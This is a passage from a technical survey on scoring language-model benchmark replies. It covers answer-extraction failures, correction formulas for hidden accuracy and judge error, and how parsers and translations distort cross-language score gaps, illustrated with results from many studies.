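The 99.9% figure measures how often the pipeline returned a result, not how often that result was right. To check accuracy, the study's first author read 1,280 replies and disagreed with the pipeline on 17, or 1.3%. Apart from replies to 100 randomly chosen open questions, the sample contained only replies that the pipeline had marked wrong or couldn't read. The check was therefore good at finding correct answers that received no credit, but it would have missed most wrong answers that were marked correct.

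The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of what happened after GPT-4o-mini returned "NONE". The reply was left unscored according to one passage and passed to the rules according to another. Leaving it unscored is safer, because a loose pattern could extract a letter from a reply that GPT-4o-mini had correctly classified as containing no answer.

### How closely extractors agree with people

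Molfese and colleagues compared rules, first-token probabilities and xFinder with human readers. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Phi, Qwen, Mistral and SmolLM families. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, and from two sets of science questions. Each model answered under four prompts:

- **No format:** the prompt asked only for the correct answer.
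- **Reasoning:** the model had to explain its reasoning and then write "Answer:" and a letter.
- **Fixed format:** the model had to write only "Answer:" and a letter.
- **Examples:** the prompt included five solved questions.

Four doctoral students read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux replies, 250 for each prompt. They recorded the option the model had chosen, or "no valid answer", without seeing the reference answer or the model's name. All four read the same 200 replies, and each read another 200 alone.

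The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If both readers use each of four letters equally often, p_e is 0.25. Agreement on 94% of replies then gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.92. The table shows kappa multiplied by 100.

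| Compared with human readers | No format | Reasoning | Fixed format | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (18 patterns) | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-token probability | 74.7 | not tested | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Qwen (0.5 billion) | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format, the rules agreed with people almost as well as xFinder did, so a second model added little. Reasoning lowered both methods' agreement with people, although the prompt still asked for a marked answer at the end. People still agreed with each other, which suggests that most of these replies were clear enough for a careful reader.

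In many of its errors, xFinder returned a letter for a reply that had no valid answer. These cases made up most of its disagreements with the students. The students found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 replies with reasoning, but in only 5 of those with the fixed format. Of the 29, 11 contained conflicting answers and 10 had reached the 512-token limit.

The choice of extractor could change whether reasoning seemed to help. On MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.2% with the fixed format and 38.8% with reasoning when the rules extracted its answers, so reasoning seemed to make it worse. With xFinder, the model scored 44.3% and 44.9%. The rules probably missed some correct answers in the longer replies, but xFinder may have credited some answers that the model hadn't given.

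All the benchmarks were in English, and the models were small. Larger models may write clearer endings, as the high extraction rate for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggests, so these kappa values are not a good guide to current systems.

### When the extractor answers the question

A model used as an extractor may be able to answer the benchmark question itself. Suppose the tested model's output is "It depends on the family", and the extractor returns B based on its own information that people in that country wait for the elders. The tested model then gets a point for an answer the extractor supplied.

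Molfese and colleagues tested for this with artificial replies that contained no answer. Some consisted of a list of all the options and a statement that the correct one was easy to identify. xFinder should have returned "[No valid answer]" every time. With one wording, xFinder-Llama returned a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. About 40% of these replies (0.589 × 0.682) would therefore have been marked correct. Guessing on every question would have scored about 25%, so xFinder-Llama must have been solving some of the questions.

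xFinder-Qwen behaved differently. Given a reply that began "The correct option is:" and then listed every option, it returned a letter 96.9% of the time, but only 23.1% of those letters were correct. This is no better than guessing, though even a guess gives the tested model an undeserved point on almost a quarter of such replies.

The researchers also used Gemini 1.5 Flash to create 2,000 contradictory replies, which they checked by hand. In half of them, the reasoning supported one option but the final answer was another. The rest argued for several options. xFinder-Llama flagged only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second. xFinder-Qwen flagged 0.6% and 0.9%.

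The 1.9% partly reflects a difference in definitions. Yu and colleagues designed xFinder to take the answer that follows the reasoning, so it worked as designed when it returned a final letter that the reasoning contradicted. This difference doesn't explain its results on replies with several answers, because a reply that endorses A, B, C and D has no single answer to extract. Contradictions were also much rarer in real replies, where the students found conflicting answers in 23 of 1,000.

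These results support hiding the reference answer from an extractor for lettered questions. The extractor doesn't need it, since a program can compare the letters afterwards, and hiding it removes the risk that the extractor will read a vague reply as the answer it was shown. A judge has to see the reference answer, which is a good reason to use judges only for questions without fixed options.

The extractor should also be able to return "no answer", and its prompt should tell it not to supply an answer that the reply doesn't give. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read text in images, instructs its extractor not to infer missing answers or correct the tested model's reasoning. If the extractor can't identify a final answer, the reply counts as wrong. But this instruction may not be enough, because xFinder was trained with a label for invalid answers and still returned letters.

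Hiding the question from the extractor is a stronger measure, because it makes the question much harder to solve. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their classifier without the question, and it was 97.3% accurate on multiple-choice replies, compared with 97.7% for the version that saw the question. But some replies can't be understood without the question. For example, a reader needs it to tell that "No. Wait until the elders have begun" means B. An evaluator could hide the question at first and show it only for replies that the extractor can't otherwise read.

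It also helps to save each reply before extraction, as *Thinking Past the Answer* does. If the evaluator finds that an extractor was solving questions, a different extractor can then read the same replies without running the benchmark again.

### How judges treat hedged answers

A judge could also mark a correct answer wrong only because it sounds unsure. Datta and Baitalik tested this in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) with a benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and phrased every answer both assertively and with an opening hedge such as "I think" or "probably". Each question and its answers appeared in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, which made 5,120 items in total. GPT-4o-mini was given the reference answer and judged whether each answer was correct.

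A pilot with five questions seemed to show a large penalty for hedging. The judge accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). When the researchers read the errors, they found some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the sentence templates in simpler language and added automatic checks.

The penalty disappeared in the full test. The judge was right on 99.8% of items, accepting 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten wrong marks came from a question where the benchmark treated "Luna" as an incorrect name for the Moon. The full test also had 64 times as many questions as the pilot, so the repaired templates may not explain the whole change. Still, the penalty in the pilot was clearly not a general feature of the judge.

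Hedging mattered much more when the researchers showed the judge two answers and asked which was more correct, allowing ties.

| Pair | Chose assertive | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never rated a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. But when both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, when it should have called a tie. A ranking based on which of two replies a judge picks could therefore penalise a model for expressing uncertainty, even when its answers are just as accurate. A benchmark that compares each reply with a reference answer would avoid this bias.

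The study used one judge and one prompt, and the researchers had not yet compared the judge's marks with human ones. The hedges it tested were also simpler than those in answers about customs. "I think it is Paris" names one city and expresses some doubt, whereas "Usually not acceptable, though customs vary" makes a claim about how many people hold a view, and a judge has to decide whether that claim matches the reference answer. The 99.8% result doesn't show how well a judge would handle replies of the second kind.

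## Checking the extractor and calculating its effect

An evaluator who knows that an extractor makes mistakes still needs to find out how much they change the score. The effect of extraction failures depends on four quantities:

- u is the share of replies from which the extractor gets no answer.
- a is the accuracy among the replies it reads.
- h is the hidden accuracy, the share of extraction failures that a careful human reader would score as correct.
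- k is the number of options per question.

Suppose for now that there are no misreadings. With N questions, the extractor reads (1 − u)N replies, of which (1 − u)aN are correct. A human reader would find another uhN correct answers among the failures. Dividing the total by N gives the corrected score:

(1 − u)a + uh

The results file gives u and a, but not h. Each common way of treating failures amounts to a guess about h.

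| Treatment | Assumed h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 0 | (1 − u)a |
| Chance credit | 1/k | (1 − u)a + u/k |
| Dropping failures | a | a |
| Upper bound | 1 | (1 − u)a + u |

Dropping failures gives a score of a, because it divides the (1 − u)aN correct answers by the (1 − u)N replies that the extractor read. The corrected score, (1 − u)a + uh, is also a when h = a.

### The same replies, different gaps

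Suppose a benchmark asks the same four-option questions in English and in language X. In English, the extractor fails on 5% of replies, and 70% of the rest are correct (u = 0.05, a = 0.70). In X, it fails on 40%, and 65% of the rest are correct (u = 0.40, a = 0.65).

| Treatment | English | Language X | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 66.5% | 39.0% | 27.5 points |
| Chance credit | 67.8% | 49.0% | 18.8 points |
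| Corrected, h = 0.5 in both | 69.0% | 59.0% | 10 points |
| Dropping failures | 70.0% | 65.0% | 5 points |
| Upper bound | 71.5% | 79.0% | −7.5 points |

The replies are the same in every row. A study of Indian languages, covered in the next section, applies several of these treatments.

The strict score and the upper bound always differ by the failure rate, u, so u alone shows how much the score could depend on how unreadable replies are counted. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked models to predict how real people had answered surveys. In one test on values in 63 countries, 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were unreadable. Its accuracy was 18% with those replies excluded and 3% with them counted as wrong. The upper bound would be about 88%, so neither figure is a very useful measure of what the model could predict.

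Splitting a score into u and a can also show why it changed. *LogicSkills* reports on a small Llama model that was trained to translate sentences into logical notation and build counterexamples, then tested on a third skill, deciding which conclusions follow from a set of premises. After the training, accuracy on this third skill fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. The share of replies in which the extractor found a choice (u) fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those replies (a) hardly moved, from 37.7% to 35.0%. Multiplying u by a for each version gives the reported scores. The trained model often copied out the conclusions or repeated steps without choosing any, so h was probably low. The loss was real, but it happened mostly because the model finished with an answer less often.

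*MMMU* (2023), a benchmark with questions about images, picks an option at random when extraction fails on a multiple-choice item, as *MMLU-Pro* (2024) does. This raises the score by u/k on average, but the random picks add noise. With 1,000 questions in language X, 400 answers would be picked at random, and two scorings of the same replies could easily differ by a point. Adding u/k to the score directly avoids this noise.

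### Why dropping failures biases the score

Dropping replies from which the extractor gets no answer gives the right score only if those replies are correct as often as the others. They are likely to be correct less often when they are replies to harder questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy is 60%. The extractor finds an answer in every reply to an easy question but in only half of the replies to hard ones, which are longer. Excluding the 25 replies where extraction fails leaves an average of 52.5 correct answers out of 75, or 70%. This score is 10 points too high because the remaining questions are easier on average. Strict scoring, which counts failed extractions as wrong, gives 52.5%, which is 7.5 points too low.

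Real failures often follow this pattern. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, for example, Apertus 70B's failure rate rose from 0.1% on easy science questions to 21.2% on graduate-level ones.

Replies that reach the token limit cause a similar bias. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excluded them from its data, which included Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. In one set, this removed 8.6% of the solutions and lowered the error rate from 37.1% to 31.2%. When the researchers tripled the limit, the model still failed to finish 37% of the problems where it had been cut off. As the paper acknowledges, the lower error rate describes the model only on problems where it stops writing.

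Srivastava and colleagues also exclude unreadable replies, arguing that contradictory answers and endless repetition are faults of the model, not the parser. That is a better reason to count these replies as wrong than to exclude them.

Dropping failures can even produce a score above the highest possible score. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) divided 8,640 tasks into 1,440 groups of six and gave a group credit only if all six answers were correct. Missing replies affected 144 groups.

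| Treatment of missing replies | Single tasks | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 83.46% | 34.86% |
| Dropped | 85.29% | 38.73% |
| All assumed correct | 85.60% | 36.53% |

For groups, the "dropped" score is 2.2 points above the upper bound because it leaves out groups already known to have failed. In 120 of the 144 groups, at least one of the replies that arrived was wrong, so the group would have failed whatever the missing replies contained.

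When few replies fail to parse, it makes little difference to a model's score whether they are dropped or counted as wrong. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules and dropped replies that its extractor couldn't parse. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%. The Sonnet reply that the extractor couldn't parse contained two answers, the second correcting the first, so a human reader could have scored it.

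An evaluator comparing two conditions can also keep only the items for which the extractor found an answer in both. Both conditions are then scored on the same items, but those items may still be easier than the full set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, used this method to compare three prompts. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by about three points on each prompt, and the ranking of the prompts stayed the same.

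### How much hidden accuracy would close the gap

If h is the same in both languages, the corrected gap is the strict gap minus h times the difference in failure rates. Setting this to zero gives the break-even hidden accuracy:

h* = (strict score in English − strict score in X) / (u in X − u in English)

h* = (0.665 − 0.390) / (0.40 − 0.05) ≈ 0.79

The gap narrows by 3.5 points for every 10 percentage points of accuracy among X's replies that the extractor couldn't parse. To close the gap, 79% of those replies would have to be correct, compared with 65% of the replies it could parse. This could happen if the extraction failures were purely a matter of format, but it would be surprising if they came from long replies to hard questions.

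The two languages may also have different hidden accuracies, but English has so few failures that its value hardly matters. Changing it from 0.79 to 0 or 1 would move the break-even value for X only to 0.69 or 0.81.

Without any assumption about h, the gap could be between −12.5 points (English's strict score minus X's upper bound) and 32.5 points (English's upper bound minus X's strict score). *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages affect models' yes-or-no judgments, calculates this kind of range for its main result by assigning every unreadable reply the least favourable answer and then the most favourable. The paper describes both extremes as implausible, but they are still useful. If X's upper bound were below English's strict score, correct answers that the extractor missed could not close the gap. Here the range includes zero, so someone has to read the replies.

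### Estimating hidden accuracy from a sample

Guessing h is risky because published audits give very different values. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, read 728 small-model replies in which their script had found no answer. Only seven contained an answer, so h was at most 1%. Most of the models had failed to choose, for example by repeating all the options.

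*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Ganguly, 2026) found the opposite in a synthetic test. The scorer marked 154 of 400 replies correct when the model had no hint, and none of 400 when it had a misleading one. Every rejected reply gave the correct answer followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested. After Ganguly deleted the marker, the scorer marked all 800 replies correct and the apparent effect of the hint disappeared. In a second test, an AI reviewed 12 rejected replies and found that six gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students".

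To estimate h for language X, the evaluator draws 100 replies at random from the extraction failures in X. Annotators then apply the earlier rule for reading replies. Suppose 50 of the 100 turn out to be correct. The 95% margin of error on h is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. Because h applies only to the 40% of replies that failed, the margin on X's score is 0.40 × 10, or about 4 points. The corrected score is therefore 59%, give or take 4. In English, the same amount of reading would leave a margin of only half a point, so most of the reading should go to the language with more failures.

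This margin covers only the uncertainty from reading a sample of the failures. If the benchmark's 1,000 questions are themselves a sample from a larger pool, the choice of questions adds a margin of about 3 points. The two errors are independent and partly cancel, so the combined margin is about 5 points, less than their sum of 7.

The sample has to be random, since the first 100 failures in a file may all come from one subject. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) drew one reply at random for each combination of benchmark, model, question language and requested answer language. Every reply had a 1 in 960 chance of selection. The reviewers couldn't see the model's name or the automatic marks, and they finalized their ratings before anyone compared them with those marks. An audit of failures can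 use the same safeguards, but if it samples equal numbers of failures from models with different failure rates, it has to weight the results by each model's number of failures.

The simple margin formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If none of the 100 replies were correct, it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Epstein uses for model scores, would instead give a range from 0% to 3.7%.

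### Adding a term for misreadings

The annotators should also read a random sample of the replies from which the extractor did get an answer. Let g be the share of those replies that gained a point they hadn't earned, and m the share that missed a point they had earned. The corrected score becomes

(1 − u)(a − g + m) + uh

Suppose that among 100 such replies in language X, three wrongly gained a point and one wrongly lost a point. X's score is then 0.60 × (0.65 − 0.03 + 0.01) + 0.40 × 0.5 = 57.8%, instead of 59.0%.

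In English, misreadings may matter more than failures because the extractor reads 95% of the replies. If the English sample had the same numbers of errors, its margin would add nearly 4 points of uncertainty to the score, compared with half a point from the failures.

Khatun and Brown's audit shows why both samples are necessary. Their script was right about 99% of the failures, but it misread 86 (8%) of the 1,081 replies from which it extracted an answer. Checking only the failures would have missed those errors.

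A model judge can misread replies often enough to distort a comparison between languages. Yeom and colleagues tested a judge on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. The judge marked 66.0% of the sampled replies correct, while reviewers marked 37.9% correct. Using the judge's marks on the full benchmark would have reduced the gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8. The researchers switched to matching option letters, which agreed with the reviewers on the chosen option 98.1% of the time.

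A standard formula shows how a lenient judge narrows a gap. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct replies that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong replies that it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share of replies that the judge accepts is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same in both languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (q₁ + q₀ − 1). In Yeom and colleagues' MMMLU sample, q₀ was 0.526, and the overall shares imply that q₁ was about 0.96. A multiplier of about 0.49 would have reduced the gap to roughly 10 points. The gap measured by the judge was much smaller, so the judge was probably more lenient in Hindi. The estimate is rough, partly because the reviewers also rejected correct options with wrong explanations.

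Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from a hand-marked sample and publishing the corrected score with a confidence interval. The correction works well for an accurate judge, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.2, for example, a one-point error in p becomes a five-point error in θ.

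The formula lets an evaluator reuse one hand-marked sample for several models, but only if the judge treats all their replies alike. Reusing a sample across languages is riskier. On one set of free-text questions, Yeom and colleagues' judge accepted the same share of replies as the reviewers when the prompt asked for English, but a share 14 percentage points lower when it asked for Hindi. Each language had only about 50 replies, but the gap is enough to justify a separate sample for each language.

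### Two audits compared

The *LogicSkills* audit used a sample balanced across tasks and languages, with both correct and incorrect answers. The checker judged only whether the extracted answer matched the reply, not whether that answer was correct. This design is sound, but GPT-4o was both the extractor and the first checker, so it could have missed its own mistakes. A person reread ten approved extractions and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the Wilson interval still includes error rates as high as 28%.

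The audit in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* is stronger because people read every sampled reply. They found two errors for Llama 3.1 8B and none for the other 16 models. With only 100 replies checked per model, the error rate could still be as high as 3.7% where they found none, but that is low enough for most purposes.

Neither audit could have estimated h well, because both sampled from all replies together. If an extractor fails on 2% of replies, a sample of 100 will contain about two failures. Khatun and Brown avoided this problem by sampling the two groups separately, which works better when failures are rare.

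### What to report

A reader needs six things to check a score and recalculate it:

- The full prompt in each language, with the token limit.
- The extractor's code, or the name and prompt of the model used as an extractor. This should include any rules added after reading replies. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) developed some of its rules this way, but it applied the final set to every model and didn't let the parser use the reference answers.
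- The failure rate for each model and language. In *AMEL*, the overall rate was 7.1%, but it was 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. The last two often gave conditional replies such as "This depends on".
- The audit results for both failures and readable replies, including how the evaluator chose the samples, how many replies people read and how often the annotators agreed.
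- The score under at least two treatments, normally strict scoring and the corrected score. If there was no audit, the upper bound can replace the corrected score.
- The saved replies, including those that the extractor couldn't read.

Evaluators sometimes save only the replies their parser could read. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) did this, and its main data is missing 72 planned entries because of parse failures or failed calls. Nobody can now check whether the replies that failed to parse contained answers. The researchers did use the saved replies to correct other errors.

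Saving a model's replies lets researchers correct even large scoring errors without running the model again. *Learning to Look* (2026) first scored a model at 8.9% on MMMU, largely because the default rules couldn't extract the answers from its long explanations. Rescoring the same replies with better rules gave 55.1%. Epstein rescored saved replies after correcting a reference answer about treatment after rheumatic fever. The old answer came from a 2017 review, and 19 of the 28 models had lost the point for giving the current guideline's answer.

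## How the gap differs between languages

The failure rates of 5% and 40% came from an invented example, but real rates can differ even more. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) used one parser for English and six Indian languages. The parser found no answer in 9% of one model's English replies and in 59% of its Telugu replies. Part of such a difference comes from the model, which may ignore the requested format more often in Telugu, and part comes from extraction rules that suit English better than other languages.

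### Rules that only fit English

Many extractors look for Latin letters, English phrases and spaces between words. All the replies below choose B, "not acceptable", on the dinner question, but a rule written for English could miss every one of them.

| Reply | Language | Why the rule misses it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "उत्तर: बी" | Hindi | The letter B is spelled out in Devanagari script | List the local spellings of each option letter |
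| "정답은 B입니다." | Korean | No space separates B from the ending after it | Check only for Latin letters next to B |
| "最终答案：Ｂ" | Chinese | The colon and the letter are wide characters with their own codes | Convert wide characters to ordinary ones first |
| "Respuesta final: B" | Spanish | The marker is not "Final answer:" | Accept translations that a native speaker has checked |
| "Это неприемлемо." | Russian | The reply gives the option's text in Russian | Search for the translated option text |

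The pattern `\b[ABC]\b`, the last rule in the cascade for the dinner question, fails on the Korean reply because Python counts Korean characters as parts of words and so treats "B입니다" as a single word. Chinese and Japanese have the same problem because they don't put spaces between words. The pattern `(?<![A-Za-z])[ABC](?![A-Za-z])` works in all three languages because it requires only that no Latin letter touches the option letter.

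Option text is harder, because a model may inflect a label, misspell it or write it in another script. The problem grows with the number of labels. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, ask models about smells, and one of their tasks has 138 possible descriptors. They also ran part of the benchmark in 21 languages and combined the answers by majority vote. This vote works only if a program can match words in different languages to the same label.

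Transliteration and fuzzy matching can help with this. Transliteration rewrites a word letter by letter in another alphabet, so the Russian "ваниль" becomes "vanil". Fuzzy matching then compares the result with each permitted label and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. "Vanil" needs two more letters to become the seven-letter "vanilla", so the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The Russian for "mint" becomes "myata", which needs three edits and has a similarity of only 0.4. Transliteration works for words the languages share, but other words need a translated list of labels.

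Fuzzy matching is risky when opposite labels have similar spellings. The Russian words for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", "приемлемо" and "неприемлемо", differ by two letters out of eleven, a similarity of 0.82. A program that accepted the first label above 0.7 would find "vanilla", but it could also record the opposite of the model's answer about dinner. The program should instead compare the reply with every label and choose the closest, but return "no answer found" if that label's similarity is low or barely higher than the next label's. Without these limits, it would make the same mistake as the rule that recorded "The object is a nail" as "Yes".

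### Numbers in eleven languages

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much number formats alone can matter. They tested eleven models on all 250 school mathematics problems in MGSM, in English and in professional translations into ten other languages. The prompt, also translated, asked for the reasoning first and then a whole number after "Answer:", "Réponse:" or the equivalent.

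The researchers first used the parser published on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests and benchmarks. It discards everything before the translated marker, deletes all commas and takes the last number left, treating a dot as a decimal point. It then removes any trailing zeros after the decimal point. If the marker is missing, it returns nothing, so a reply to a French question that ended in "Answer: 18" would fail.

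Their own parser ignores the marker and takes the last number in the reply. It drops a final ".00" or ",00" and deletes all remaining dots, commas and spaces. The table shows what each parser's code does with five numbers.

| The model writes | It means | Kaggle parser | Revised parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2,000" | two thousand, in English | 2000 | 2000 |
| "2.000" | two thousand, in German | 2 | 2000 |
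| "2 000" | two thousand, in French | 000 | 2000 |
| "18,00" | eighteen, as a price in French | 1800 | 18 |
| "2.5" | two and a half, in English | 2.5 | 25 |

The error in the last row is harmless on MGSM, where the answers are whole numbers. Peter and colleagues warn that their parser needs revision before use on another task. The language of a reply doesn't always show whether a dot is a decimal point or a thousands separator, because decimals are written with a comma in Spain and a dot in Mexico. Asking for digits without a thousands separator avoids some of these problems.

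Bengali has its own digits, and some models used them. A one-to-one conversion of the ten digits was enough to repair this.

The test questions had errors too. One English problem says that "every second glass" costs 60% of the price, but the German version applies this discount to "each additional glass". The researchers therefore corrected both the questions and the parser, and measured the effect of each correction separately. The table shows some of the accuracies they measured.

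| Model and language | Original | New extraction only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2% | 91.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% |

The gap between GPT-5's English and French scores was initially 17.6 points. The new parser reduced it to 7.6 points, and correcting the questions as well reduced it to 1.2, or three questions out of 250. In Japanese, the new parser made no difference, and all of the improvement came from correcting the questions.

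The Bengali result is the most striking. The original scores made Gemma 3 27B look bad at mathematics in Bengali, and worse than the smaller Gemma 3 12B, which scored 74.0%. With the new extraction, the 27B model scored 86.4% and the 12B model scored 80.8%.

On the original scores, every model did worse in the other languages than in English, even in widely used ones such as French. After both corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in the eleven languages were within 1.2 points of each other, GPT-5's within 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's within 2.0, and none of the three did best in English.

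The gap narrowed partly because of how the researchers found the faulty questions. They looked for translated questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked that models could now solve them. The errors they show are real, but revising questions until strong models succeed tends to raise those models' scores. The measured effect of the new parser doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers also tested the parser on the original questions.

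The gap also didn't close for every model. With both corrections, gpt-oss-20b still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English. Peter and colleagues point out that a harder test could still show large differences between languages, since the best models now get nearly everything right on this one.

### Six Indian languages

Swastik R's audit used 980 questions about images: 400 from MathVista, which tests mathematics with charts and diagrams, 400 from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 180 from MMMU. Software translated the questions and options into three Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Bengali and Marathi) and three Dravidian ones (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). The images stayed the same. Eight models answered every question in all seven languages. Each prompt included an instruction, in the same language as the question, to reply with only a letter or a number.

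The options kept their Latin letters in every language. For the 762 multiple-choice questions, the parser took the first A, B, C or D standing alone or, if there was none, the last capital A to D anywhere in the reply. It could not recognise option letters in Indian scripts, the words "yes" and "no", or the text of an option. The fallback could also misread a reply by recording C if, for example, a Tamil explanation mentioned CO2 and gave no option letter.

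The parser did better on the 218 numerical questions, where it converted Indian digits before taking the last number. It counted answers within 5% of the reference as correct.

All eight models scored lower in every Indian language than in English, by 9.8 to 24.9 points on average. They also did worse in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. The table shows how often extraction failed. It also shows the gap between the two language families when Swastik R counted failures as wrong, dropped them, gave them credit at the rate of chance, or counted them all as correct.

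| Model | Failures: English | Indo-Aryan | Dravidian | Gap in points: strict | Dropped | Chance credit | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 54.3% | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | −19.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.2% | 23.5% | 29.6% | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.8% | 5.8% | 9.8% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 17.3% | 22.2% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −1.4 |
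| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.3% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.4% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 2.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 6.3% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

About two thirds of Aya-Vision-8B's 13.2-point gap depends on how the scorer treats failures. Under the two milder treatments, the gap is 4.5 and 4.1 points in the paper's tables, but its text gives a range of 4.1 to 6.2.

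The gap would disappear if about 41% of the parsing failures in both language families were really correct, but that looks a little too high. Among the Dravidian replies that the parser could read, about 30% scored as correct. The true figure may be nearer 37%, because the reference answers prevented the scorer from crediting Aya on about a fifth of the questions in any language. Even then, the failures would have to be correct more often than the readable replies. That is possible if Aya tends to answer in words when it knows the answer, but nobody has yet published a reading of the failures. Swastik R has released a protocol and a script for doing this.

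Many failures appear to have been answers in prose. Aya's replies averaged 123 characters in English and 310 to 514 in Indian languages. InternVL2.5-8B usually answered with a single letter in English and a full sentence in Indian languages. If a model wrote "the second option is right" in Kannada, this parser would find no answer, even though the model had given one.

Aya's developers trained it for 23 languages, including Hindi but none of the other five. Extraction failed on 15.5% of its Hindi replies and on more than half of its replies in each Dravidian language. Limited training could explain a weaker grasp of both the questions and the instructions, and the two effects can't be separated using the failure rates alone. In UrduMMLU, a few small models had a weaker grasp of the instructions when these were in Urdu.

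Extraction failures can also hide part of the gap between languages. Extraction failed more often on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's English answers than on its answers in Indian languages, mainly because the model wrote long workings for numerical questions without a clear final number. In English, it scored 63.9% on multiple-choice questions and 2.8% on numerical ones. Its low English score made its drop in the Indian languages look smaller.

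Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the picture again. Swastik R tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a translated instruction to think first.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.8 points | −6.1 points |
| Bengali | −14.4 points | +13.4 points |
| Kannada | −11.4 points | +17.0 points |
| Hindi | −9.2 points | +13.0 points |
| Marathi | +3.3 points | −3.7 points |

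The model's poor Bengali results in the second column may partly reflect parsing failures rather than weak reasoning, since the third column suggests that its longer replies were harder to parse. But accuracy also fell from about 41% to 28% among the Bengali replies that the parser could read, so extraction doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Answers lost in translation

A correct letter can still be scored as wrong if the reference answer is in a different form. For 114 MathVista questions, the reference answer was the text of an option rather than its letter. Translation changed some of these texts slightly, for example from "6cm" to "6 cm". For the five models that ran on outside servers, the scoring code could credit all 114 questions in English but only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. This difference alone could add as much as 9.2 points to the drop in score from English.

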